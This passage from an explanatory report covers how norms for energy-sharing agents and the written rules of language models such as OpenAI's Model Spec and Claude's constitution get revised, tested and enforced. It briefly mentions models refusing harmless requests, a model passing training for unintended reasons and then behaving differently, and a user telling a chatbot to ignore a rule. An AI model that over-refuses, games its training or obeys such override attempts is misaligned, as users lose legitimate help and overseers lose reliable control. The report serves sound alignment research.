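If the component simply counts violations, it has the same weakness as π-NoCCHIO, because leaving a neighbour's ventilator short of power counts no more than buying too much from the national grid. Designers therefore need to rank or weight the norms before such a case arises.

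A supervisor that checks only the present action can also let an agent reach a state where every available action breaks a rule. Suppose a home with a dialysis machine needs 1,000 watt-hours between six and seven in the evening. The rules require it to keep the machine running, but forbid any home to take more than 400 watt-hours from the shared supply and the national grid combined. At five, the home has 800 watt-hours in its battery, and its agent sells 500. No rule forbids the sale, so the supervisor allows it. At six, the home has 300 watt-hours left and may take 400 more. It would have had enough without the sale, but now it is 300 short and the agent cannot avoid breaking a rule.

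The old policy makes this mistake more likely. When the agent learned how profitable it is to sell at five, it could still draw full power at six, and the supervisor does not correct that estimate.

Designers could give the supervisor a model of how supply and demand change, so that it can reject actions that lead to a dead end. But the model would have to predict shortages and the behaviour of the other homes. A simpler remedy is to work backwards from the dead end and add a rule that applies earlier. For example, if homes with dialysis machines must keep at least 600 watt-hours in their batteries before the evening, the supervisor will block the sale. This works only if someone anticipates each dead end.

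Dargasz explains that constraints of this kind also cannot enforce a duty without a deadline. Suppose a household must eventually return the energy it borrowed from a neighbour. As long as it can still return the energy later, it has not broken the rule, so the supervisor never detects a violation. A deadline at the end of the month would make a violation possible, but a supervisor that looks only one step ahead would not act until the last moment, when the household may have no energy to return.

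### Changing the weights of different values

A supervisor works well for rules with clear limits, but residents may instead want the agents to give somewhat more weight to inclusiveness and less to comfort. An agent that learned from a single averaged reward cannot separate these two values.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each value and can keep a separate estimate for each. It then combines the estimates when it chooses an action. The simplest way is to multiply each estimate by a weight and add up the results:

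score of action a = w₁ · Q₁(s, a) + w₂ · Q₂(s, a)

Here Q₁ might be the estimate for comfort and Q₂ the estimate for inclusiveness. Designers can change the weights after training and leave the estimates alone:

| Action | Comfort | Inclusiveness | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Draw full power | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Draw half power | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

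With the original weights, the agent draws full power. With the new ones, it draws half power from the next step.

It is hard to predict from the weights alone when an agent will switch. Here, it switches when the weight on comfort falls below about 0.56. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.57 to 0.55 halves the household's draw. In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput argues that weights are easy for machines to use but hard for people, and objects that anyone using them must assume moral values can be traded against each other at a numerical rate.

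Some compromises cannot win under any weights. In the earlier choice between keeping energy, giving it away and splitting it, suppose splitting scores only 0.45 on both comfort and inclusiveness. If the weights add up to 1, splitting always scores 0.45 overall, while one of the other actions always scores at least 0.5. Residents who want the agent to split the energy would need a different formula, such as one that uses the lower of an action's two scores instead of their weighted sum.

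Changing the weights, like adding a new rule, can make outdated the agent's long-term estimates, such as the value of charging the battery at noon. Designers can reduce this problem by training several policies in advance with different weights and choosing among them later.

Designers cannot add a value this way if the agent never trained on it. If residents adopt health as a new value, the agent has no estimates of how each action affects health. Entering 0 for every action would not change the ranking, because 0 multiplied by any weight is still 0. The same limitation applies when a rule changes within an existing value. The medical exception changes which actions count as equitable, but the stored equity estimates still reflect the old rule. In both cases, the designers have to train new estimates but can keep those for the other values.

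### Asking users to settle dilemmas

Users of Chaput's method choose an action when values conflict, rather than setting weights, and the method reuses their choice in similar situations. The agents learn their actions in a training phase, and Chaput freezes those actions for deployment.

During training, separate learners explore different trade-offs. One gives all four values equal weight, and the other four each put a weight of 0.9 on one value and about 0.033 on each of the rest. These weights only guide exploration. In deployment, the agent has the actions from all five learners available and makes each decision as follows:

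1. It discards dominated actions. One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one.
2. It compares the remaining actions with thresholds that the user has set for each value.
3. If any action meets every threshold, the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest total.
4. If none does, the situation is a dilemma. The agent checks whether it falls within a context, which is a range of situations that the user has already defined, and if so takes the action the user chose for that context.
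5. If no context applies, the agent asks the user to choose an action and define a new context.

The thresholds are percentages because the raw estimates mean little to a user. Estimates grow as training continues, so an estimate of 6 may be good after a short training run but poor after a long one. Each agent therefore calculates a maximum, which is what its estimate would have been if every reward had been perfect. An action with an estimate of 6 reaches 86% of the maximum if the maximum is 7, but only 55% if it is 11.

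Suppose drawing full power reaches 90% on comfort and 20% on inclusiveness, and drawing half power reaches 50% and 70%. Neither action dominates the other, and if the user requires at least 60% on both values, neither is acceptable, so the agent asks the user to choose. The user chooses half power and applies that choice to a context defined as six to ten in the evening with available energy below 30%. At seven the next evening, with energy at 20%, the agent draws half power without asking. At eleven, outside that context, it asks again. If the user had required only 50% on comfort, half power would have been acceptable and the agent would not have asked.

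Without thresholds, the agent would ask far too often. Chaput first tried treating any situation with more than one undominated action as a dilemma, but this made every situation a dilemma, because an action that is excellent on all four values does not dominate one that is terrible on three and very slightly better on the fourth.

*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (2023) says that the method quickly learns to settle dilemmas and reduces the cognitive load on users. Chaput's thesis supports this with one run in which Chaput was the only user. The agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most often in the first 50 steps or so and only occasionally after that. It also removed actions that differed by 3% or less on every quantity, which left 2 to 6 options instead of 8 to 25.

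The run shows that a few answers can cover many situations, even though Chaput had set the thresholds so high that every step was a dilemma. Residents might still find the questions hard to manage. Chaput had designed the system and knew what the observations meant, but calls the interface "most certainly confusing for lay users".

In principle, the method makes it easy to update a user's choice. If the user comes to think that a neighbour's ventilator should come first, they can replace the action stored for evening shortages, and the agent will use the new one in the next dilemma. Chaput's prototype did not offer this option. Even with it, the replacement would have no effect when some action meets every threshold, because the agent does not consult the contexts then.

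A more serious limitation is that the agent cannot adapt its frozen actions when the rules change, so Chaput suggests alternating between training and deployment. But each context stores a particular action, which may no longer exist after retraining. Chaput considers storing a formula instead, such as "choose the action that is best for well-being". This could still apply after retraining, but a user would find it harder to specify a formula than to choose between actions.

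### Correcting the reasons behind a decision

A resident who says "draw half power" has not explained why, so the agent cannot tell whether the neighbour's ventilator mattered. Dargasz designed an agent that learns from corrections that include a reason. It has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river, and other people may fall in on their own and drown. The agent starts without moral rules and can learn two:

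- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

These are default rules, which apply unless a higher-ranked rule defeats them. Suppose someone is drowning, and a person on the bridge blocks the only quick route to them. The agent cannot follow both the rule to rescue people and the rule against pushing. If it has not ranked them, it picks one at random, say the rule against pushing. A moral judge, which can be a person or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent adds the rescue rule if it does not already have it, and ranks it above the rule it just followed. The next time it faces the same conflict, it attempts a rescue.

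The correction takes effect without retraining because the agent already has separate neural networks for delivering the package, rescuing people and predicting whether an action will push someone off the bridge. The ranking determines which network controls its behaviour. When the rule against pushing prevails, the agent continues its delivery but a filter blocks dangerous moves. When the duty to rescue prevails, the rescue network takes over. If a judge teaches the agent a duty that none of its networks can perform, the agent can conclude that it has the duty but can't carry it out.

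Dargasz tested the agent in a simulation, with a program rather than a person as the judge. After training the networks, Dargasz gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback and then ran 1,000 test episodes. The agent delivered the package every time. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued everyone. The two duties conflicted in 44 episodes. In all of those episodes, and in no others, the agent pushed someone off the bridge, as the judge had taught it to.

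This is good evidence that the agent learned the judge's ranking, but another agent's behavior casts doubt on the ranking itself. Dargasz also trained a multi-objective agent with a fixed weight on ethical conduct. It waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time, so it saved everyone without pushing anybody.

Dargasz replies that the multi-objective agent had learned how long people took to drown in that simulation, which would be dangerous to rely on elsewhere. The objection is fair if the time varies. But a person who knew there was time to wait would want the agent to wait, and the agent could not learn this from the judge's feedback. The reason-based agent does not consider how likely its actions are to succeed. In a version where people had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, it failed to save the drowning person in most runs, yet still gave rescue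 priority over not pushing.

Giving the agent a reason helps it apply a correction to more cases, but can also lead it to apply the correction where it shouldn't. In the neighbourhood, an agent that learned to give way "because your neighbour has a ventilator" would ignore backup batteries, as the first version of the medical exception did, unless it could reason about them.

The published procedure adds new rankings but does not remove old ones, which causes a problem when norms change. Suppose the agent has learned to rank rescue above not pushing, and a judge later corrects it to the opposite ranking. Unless the software deletes the old ranking, each rule will rank above the other. Under Dargasz's definitions, each would then defeat the other, and the agent would continue its delivery as though it had neither duty. Further feedback would not fix this, because the procedure ranks the corrected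 rule only above rules that the agent has just followed. Designers who expect norms to change should have each new ranking replace the one it contradicts, while keeping the old one in the record.

### The burden on people and the quality of their answers

Chaput was the only person who answered questions in the dilemma experiment, and Dargasz used a program as the judge. Neither therefore measured how well residents would answer over months of use, but their work does show some of what these systems would require of residents.

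To define a context in Chaput's interface, the user sets a lower and an upper limit for each observation. With eleven observations, each question requires 22 limits, or 924 across the 42 questions in the run. The user also has to choose the actions. Many limits could stay at their widest setting, but the user still has to decide which ones matter. If each step is an hour, the questions come fastest in the first two days, when the user has the least experience with the system.

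Chaput points out that nobody should have to get up at three in the morning to settle an agent's dilemma, and suggests that the agent could take a default action and save the question for later. This is sensible for a choice between comfort and cost. When the choice affects a ventilator, the default needs as much thought as the rules themselves, because the agent will act on it until someone answers.

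Feedback can become repetitive even when the agent has learned the right rule, as happened in the 2025 bridge experiment. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the agent's network had learned only to avoid pushing anyone, so the agent still stepped onto the bridge. The judge kept correcting it, and the agent ignored the corrections because it already had the relevant rule. A human judge in that position would probably lose patience or stop giving feedback. Changing the behaviour would have required retraining the network, which moral corrections could not do.

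People will also sometimes give answers that they would not give on another day, which matters more when the agent reuses them. In Chaput's run, one of the first contexts covered about 800 situations, so a single careless answer could have led to about 800 bad decisions. If a user gives their considered answer 90% of the time, an agent that asks once stores the wrong answer in 10% of cases. Asking three times on different days and using the majority answer lowers the rate to 2.8% if the mistakes are independent. But asking every question three times would turn 42 questions into 126, so it makes more sense to repeat only those that cover many situations or could put someone in danger.

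The system may also fail to detect contradictory answers. Two contexts can overlap, and the agent uses the first one it finds that fits. A user who has changed their mind may therefore define a new context while an old one still controls some of the same situations. The agent should point out the overlap and ask the user which choice to keep. Designers could also set an expiry date for stored answers, or ask users to review them when the neighbourhood adopts a new rule.

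When the questions become tiresome, users may approve whatever the agent suggests. The stored answers would then look like the users' preferences but mostly reflect the order of the options. Designers can test for this by shuffling the options and occasionally repeating a question. If a user usually picks the first option, their choice will change when the order does. Designers should then ask fewer or clearer questions, since even a careful person may start clicking through if there are too many.

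Chaput considers it safer to set the thresholds too high than too low, because the agent will then ask the user instead of making a choice the user might reject. But high thresholds offer much less protection if they produce so many questions that the user stops reading them. Chaput also warns that showing users what the agent can achieve may encourage them to lower their standards to match. The interface should therefore explain whether a low score reflects a physical shortage or poor learning.

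### When corrections should lead to new rules

Every correction is also evidence about the rules. The supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues records events as well as checking compliance, and designers can examine such a record alongside the residents' overrides and answers. Different patterns call for different responses:

| Pattern in the record | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor often blocks the agent's preferred action, and residents accept the result | The policy still reflects the old rules | Keep the rules and retrain the agent |
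| Residents often override actions that comply with the rules | The rules are wrong or out of date | Review the rules |
| Every available action often breaks a rule | The rules conflict, or earlier actions led to a dead end | Rank the norms or add an earlier rule |
| Households choose opposite actions in the same dilemma | Residents disagree | Settle the question together |

A high number of blocked actions is therefore not a reason to change the rules. For example, suppose the supervisor blocks full power in 30 of 40 shortages and residents override the result only once. Residents support the rule, but the agent is badly out of date. If residents instead override 12 actions that the supervisor approved, and 10 of those overrides give power to a home with a ventilator, the rules probably lack a medical exception. Adding one would save residents from repeating the correction in every shortage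 and protect homes whose neighbours never think to override their agents.

When the stakes are high, designers should start a review immediately after a single override, such as one that restores power to a ventilator. Lower-stakes problems may not justify an immediate review even after ten complaints, for example about a slightly cool living room.

After revising the rules, the designers need to review the stored corrections. If a household once told its agent to draw full power during evening shortages, that correction could still control the agent's behaviour after the medical exception takes effect. The designers should ask the household to confirm or delete any correction that conflicts with the new rule, and have the supervisor block the old action in the meantime.

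## Revising the written rules of language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People can give it moral rules in ordinary prose, which is easier to edit than an argumentation graph. But its behaviour also depends on billions of learned weights, which do not change when someone edits the written rules.

Suppose the neighbourhood uses such a model as a chatbot to decide on households' requests for extra power. Its policy contains the sentence "During a shortage, refuse any request for more than an equal share." After the residents adopt the medical priority, the designers add "unless the home needs the power for medical equipment". A household then writes that its ventilator's battery is low. The chatbot should refuse under the old sentence and agree under the new one.

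The new sentence can reach the chatbot's answers by four routes:

| Route | What the designers must rerun | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| They put it in the model's instructions | Nothing | In the next conversation |
| A grader model uses it to score answers during training | The grading and the training | When the retrained model replaces the old one |
| The model learns from examples that reason from it | The writing of the examples and the training | When the retrained model replaces the old one |
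| A separate classifier reads it at run time | Nothing | With the next message |

Developers often combine these routes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that different aspects of behaviour, such as safety limits and personality, often need different techniques.

### Placing the rule in the model's instructions

Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a system prompt in January 2026 to make its model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The neighbourhood's designers could add the medical exception to a system prompt, and remove it just as quickly if it caused trouble.

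The model may still not apply the new sentence as the neighbourhood's designers intended. If its developer trained it to be cautious about medical matters, it might tell the household to consult a doctor and leave the request undecided. The sentence may also conflict with other instructions from the model's developer, the designers or the household. OpenAI's Model Spec deals with such conflicts by giving each instruction a level of authority, from root at the top through system, developer and user to guideline. If the designers' rule has developer authority, a household with a sauna shouldn't be able to cancel it by telling the chatbot to ignore it.

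The designers can test whether the chatbot follows the new sentence by asking it the same questions with the old and new texts. Its answer to the ventilator request should change, but its answer to the sauna request should not. If it grants the ventilator request under both texts, it may have learned in training to favour medical needs. The designers could check this by temporarily replacing "needs the power for medical equipment" with something arbitrary, such as "has an even house number". A chatbot that applies the text would then grant requests from even-numbered houses.

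### Grading answers against the rule during training

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to change the model's weights. Fortune (2026) describes its central idea, which is that the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so that training depends less on human feedback. The original method has two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises the answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
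2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score well with it.

If the designers trained their chatbot this way, its reward model would have learned from comparisons in which the grader preferred refusing the ventilator request. They would have to repeat those comparisons with the new sentence, retrain the reward model and then retrain the chatbot. If they edited the principles but kept the old reward model, further training would reinforce the old rule. The grader can redo the comparisons itself, which is much cheaper than collecting new human ratings.

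The method draws its principles at random, so the model may get little training on a revised one. With 95 principles, as in the public constitution that Huang and colleagues compiled, each comes up about once in 95 draws, and most prompts would have nothing to do with electricity. The designers should therefore write prompts about electricity shortages and pair them with the revised principle.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a policy into short statements about an answer. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to an ordinary reward for helpfulness:

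R = R_help + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first statement and w₁ its weight, which is negative if the statement describes a fault. Suppose the old policy has one statement, "the answer grants extra power during a shortage", with a weight of −1. The designers change it to "the answer grants extra power to a home with no medical need". The table shows the rewards for requests from a home with a ventilator and from one with a nebuliser, a machine that turns asthma medicine into a mist:

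| Answer | Helpfulness | Old statement, either home | New statement, ventilator | New statement, nebuliser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grant the request | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Refuse it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The grader assigns a 95% probability that granting either request breaks the old rule. Under the new rule, it assigns only a 5% probability that the home with the ventilator has no medical need, so the chatbot learns to grant that request. For the home with the nebuliser, it assigns a 50% probability, which is high enough that the chatbot learns to refuse. The designers may have meant "medical need" to include nebulisers, but the chatbot learns the grader's interpretation.

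Rule-based rewards resemble the judgment module in the simulated neighbourhood because explicit statements and a visible formula produce the reward. When the designers change a statement, they have to check the weights and repeat the reinforcement learning. Repeated retraining may also reduce the network's ability to learn. A higher reward afterwards shows only that the chatbot satisfies the grader, so people should check a sample of answers themselves, including some about equipment that is hard for the grader to classify.

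### Teaching the model to reason from the text

Deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method from 2024, teaches a model the content of a policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. The developers give a model prompts together with the relevant policy, and for each prompt it writes out how the policy applies and then an answer. A grader with access to the policy selects the best examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the policy when needed. They then use reinforcement learning, again with a grader that has access to the policy.

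Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude* reports that Anthropic also includes the constitution in its training data. The company's models use the constitution to generate more training data, such as simulated conversations in which its guidelines apply.

With either approach, the designers would have to replace every example that reasons from the old sentence. Otherwise the chatbot could learn both versions and recall the wrong one. They would also need new examples in which the exception doesn't apply, or the chatbot might learn to grant any request that mentions a medical device.

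The written reasoning gives the designers some additional evidence, because a chatbot that cites the medical exception when it agrees has at least learned that the exception exists. But a model can write one reason and give an answer that depends on something else. A better test is to send pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, such as whether the ventilator has a charged backup battery, and see whether the answers differ too. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It says deliberative alignment helps with this problem but does not fully solve it.

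### Checking messages with a separate classifier

A conventional content classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and is not given the policy itself. When the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that others can download and run. It receives the policy with each message, reasons about whether the message complies and returns a verdict. If the designers edit the policy, the classifier uses the new version for the next message. But this reasoning takes more time and computing power, and a conventional classifier trained on plenty of good examples may still be more accurate.

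Like the normative supervisor described earlier, a classifier can block a forbidden answer but can't write a permitted one. If the chatbot still refuses the household with the ventilator, the classifier can label the refusal a violation, but the system then has to do something about it, such as ask the chatbot for another answer or alert a person. The designers also have to update the chatbot and the classifier together. If only the chatbot has the new sentence, the classifier will block the answers the residents voted for.

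For an urgent change such as the medical exception, the designers should start by revising the instructions and the classifier, then retrain the chatbot if it keeps making mistakes.

### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024. It later put the source on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it, and said that it would not write a blog post about every update, as OpenAI explained when it released the text for anyone to reuse. Its change notes record five updates between September 2025 and October 2026:

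| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Put root authority above system authority, added principles for agents that act in the world, and made improvements based on public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section on respecting users' real-world relationships |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
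| 18 August 2026 | Clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed outdated guidance for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values, added guidance on context and human oversight, and removed most detailed style guidance |

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the written rules for its models, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final version. OpenAI says updates usually come from public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its safety policies, and new products or capabilities. It tries to keep the behaviour described in the rules up to three months ahead of what its models do.

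OpenAI's mental health guidance of October 2025 shows that a model's written rules and its training can be only loosely connected. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognise and respond better to distress. On 27 October, it extended the written guidance to delusions and mania. The two changes probably belong to the same effort, so OpenAI seems to have changed at least some of the behaviour before it published the text. The company said that GPT-5 Instant now handled such questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking, its slower reasoning model. The announcement gives no figures, and the claim is about the retraining, not the effect of the later wording.

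In September 2025, OpenAI added to its Model Spec the principle that agents should control and communicate side effects, for example by preferring reversible actions. In October 2026, it moved this principle from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, which they can explicitly override. Zvi Mowshowitz found the change by comparing the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He regrets the move, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes nothing in practice because users could already authorise side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the new version has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals.

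Outsiders cannot easily settle this because there is little public evidence about how OpenAI's agents follow the principle. The company uses internal tests to measure the agents' compliance. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* found that the published safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent, discusses actions that destroy data but does not clearly evaluate whether the agent stays within the scope it agreed with the user, such as by pausing for approval.

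OpenAI publishes a test of text conversations, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It has 596 prompts that cover 225 specific requirements. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The compliant answer is one haiku, because the developer's instruction has more authority. A grader model uses the Model Spec, the conversation and a short marking guide to score the answer five times from 1 to 7. The answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

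| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes made to the document after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-4o may have lost marks for following an older version. Grading the same answers against the version in force when each model was trained could show the size of this effect. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, also graded the answers and may favour those that resemble its own. Researchers checked each marking guide by hand, which reduces this risk.

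The totals also can't show whether a model has adopted one changed sentence. Each requirement has between two and three prompts on average, and passing three prompts it used to fail would raise a model's total by only half a percentage point. Testing whether a revision worked requires dozens of prompts on which the old and new texts require different answers.

When OpenAI released the October 2026 version of its model guidelines, it said that its models did not yet fully reflect the document and that it was exploring new training methods to teach them its principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. People who read the new guidelines could therefore expect behaviour that the chatbot did not yet show.

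### How Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it with a new one in January 2026. The old version was essentially a list of principles. The new one is more than 10,000 words long, and most of it explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways (The Decoder, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*). Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, although the model may not always behave as it describes.

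Anthropic's most important change was to replace unexplained principles with explanations. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and helped revise it, and others contributed, including several Claude models. The company apparently based the change on its experience with the earlier version. Techzine reports that Claude had trouble applying its guidelines in situations they did not explicitly cover.

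Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses a possible rule, "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", as an example of the problem. Anthropic worries that if Claude learned to follow this rule even when it did not help the person, Claude might come to act in general as though protecting itself mattered more than meeting people's needs. Similarly, if the neighbourhood's chatbot learned to refer every medical question to a doctor, it would fail a household that needs power for a ventilator within the hour, and it might become evasive about other urgent requests.

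Anthropic presents this as its "present understanding" of training, and the passage offers no measurements. The company promises to report in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, where Claude departs from what the company intended. Even a thorough report on a new model would not isolate the effect of the explanations, because a new model differs from its predecessor in many other ways. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one on the rules alone and one on the rules with reasons, and compare them in situations that neither text covers.

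Claude's constitution states that it is likely to change in important ways. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* asks Anthropic to commit to a process for making those changes. He suggests that Anthropic always consult at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly when it overrides either of them. This would make revisions easier to trace, but it would give no say to users or the public, whom the revisions also affect.

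OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, who can use it to tell a fault from intended behaviour, while Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. OpenAI's choice seems better for the neighbourhood, since residents can't agree to a rule they find hard to read. The designers could still give the chatbot a longer version with reasons and examples, as long as someone checks that the two versions require the same decisions.

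CNA likens OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec to Anthropic's approach, because both companies' documents now start from broad values. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two may even have widened, since the Model Spec still consists of rules for action and no longer gives much space to traits such as kindness and curiosity. Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI changed how it organises and justifies its rules, but the chain of command still determines which instruction prevails.

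### Contradictions and gaps

A sentence added to a policy can conflict with older ones that nobody reread. Suppose the chatbot's policy also forbids it to reveal one household's health problems to another. A resident asks why they have to use less power tonight, and the true answer is that the neighbour has a ventilator. The designers would probably want the chatbot to say that someone nearby has a medical need without identifying the home, but the policy doesn't include that instruction.

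Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for problems in model specifications. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the model specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. Some principles contradicted each other, some were open to several interpretations, and others were too coarse to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

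Disagreement is therefore an easy way to decide what to review first. If 20 of every 1,000 answers break the rules in ordinary scenarios, between 100 and 260 of every 1,000 would break them in the contested ones.

Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports problems even among models trained on the same specification, including refusals of harmless requests. The method also misses errors that all the models share, which is a more serious limitation for designers. If every model answered that a dialysis machine could wait until morning, comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

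*Mind the Gap* also cites work by Buyl and colleagues on cases where principles conflict or don't decide the matter. In such cases, the people or programs that rank answers for training have considerable discretion. In the neighbourhood, a grader could settle the conflict between medical priority and privacy without any resident having considered it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use contested scenarios to clarify their specifications. When developers add a principle, it makes sense to start with scenarios that test it against each existing one. Adding one principle to a policy with 95 would require testing 95 pairs, compared with 4,560 for every pair among the resulting 96.

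Once developers find a conflict between rules, they can write its resolution into the text. OpenAI's Model Spec does this for honesty and warmth by asking models to be polite but not to tell white lies. It also uses short examples of good and bad answers to hard prompts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers, and so teach little about difficult cases. An example about a ventilator with a half-charged backup battery would explain the medical exception better than one about a sauna.

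### Simulating norms that change

*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024), by Li, Sun and Qiu, describes an early experiment that used selection to keep language-model agents in line with changing norms. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers define a simulated society's initial norms and the direction in which these should develop, but do not control each step. Agents that conform better to the norms have higher fitness and are more likely to reproduce. Their strategies spread, and new norms gradually stabilise.

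Selection can work quickly. Suppose 10% of agents give priority to medical needs, the rest share equally, and the new norm makes the first group twice as likely to reproduce. The ratio of the first group to the second then doubles each generation, so the first group's share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. After four generations, most agents follow the new norm, although nobody has corrected any individual agent.

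Li and colleagues reported that their agents matched the changing norms increasingly well while keeping their general abilities. This suggests that selection can help agents follow a norm once someone has specified it. It does not help people notice that a norm has changed or decide whether it should, because the researchers chose the direction in advance and defined fitness as conformity. Selection also needs some agents that already behave in the new way. If none of the neighbourhood's chatbots ever granted a ventilator request, there would be nothing to select.

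*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) studies how norms can arise among language-model agents. CASA, a benchmark that *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes, tests whether agents are sensitive to cultural and social norms when they shop online or take part in discussion forums. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, newcomers had to infer hidden norms from a group's reactions, and often failed. Tomašev and colleagues studied norms that change over time, but used a mathematical model of people and their assistants. These later studies leave open how reliably a language model drops an old written rule after its developers revise the text and retrain it.

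### Prose compared with formal rules

A rule written in prose can cover cases that nobody listed. If the medical exception is part of an argumentation graph, someone has to program a condition that recognises medical equipment, and the exception won't cover a home that needs to refrigerate insulin until someone adds refrigerators. A language model would probably recognise that this home has a medical need. The residents can also write the exception themselves, and changing it later takes minutes.

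The disadvantage is that the designers can't calculate what a prose rule will do. With the graph, they could work out each home's new equity score before release, but with prose they have to ask the model many questions and hope that the untested ones get similar answers. The rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. One version of the model may count an asthma patient's humidifier as medical equipment and the next may not, so the designers need to repeat their tests whenever the developer updates the model.

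A more capable model would help with some of this, such as identifying which machines people can do without for an hour. But OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, and that without explicit rules people would have nothing specific to debate. The residents have to decide how cold the neighbours' living rooms may get for the sake of someone else's treatment, because a model can't derive that from medical knowledge.

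OpenAI compares its approach to a legal system, in which courts interpret a written constitution and their rulings guide later decisions. The neighbourhood could keep a short policy and add the residents' decisions on difficult requests. The chatbot would then have a precedent for how to treat insulin refrigerators, and residents could read it. As decisions accumulated, someone would have to remove those based on outdated norms.

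Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but it thinks rules make most sense where mistakes are severe enough that people need to predict and check what a model will do. By that standard, the neighbourhood should use a formal rule to stop anyone from cutting power to a ventilator, and instructions in prose for requests where a mistake would only leave someone cold for an evening. The language model could still help with the formal rule by reading a household's application and suggesting a category for its equipment. Once a nurse confirmed the category, the protection would no longer depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

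## Testing a revision before and after release

A revision can fail in the wording of the rules, the judging agents' verdicts, the learner's behaviour, or the opinion of the residents who asked for it. Designers should check these in that order because the first two checks need only the rules and take minutes, while the third needs a retrained learner and the fourth needs residents' time. The order also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a retrained agent neglects a neighbour's ventilator, the designers can blame the training only if they already know that the rules penalise the neglect.

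### Checking the rules and their verdicts

Rules that look sensible separately can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the supervisor enforces two rules: nobody may draw more than 50% of full power while a neighbour's ventilator is short of electricity, and a home with a ventilator must draw what it needs. The rules conflict if two neighbouring homes have ventilators and each needs 60% of full power during a shortage. Each must then draw 60% and also draw no more than 50%. A test with one ventilator would never reveal this conflict, so the designers should have a theorem prover search for situations in which no action complies with all the rules.

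An argumentation graph may be small enough to check completely. With the medical exception, the equity judge has two pros, two cons and one neutral argument. A home whose consumption is more than 20% above average also exceeds it by more than 10%, so only 24 combinations of conditions can occur. A program can test them all and confirm that no conflict stays unresolved, that the judge accepts each argument at least once, and that every score is between 0 and 1.

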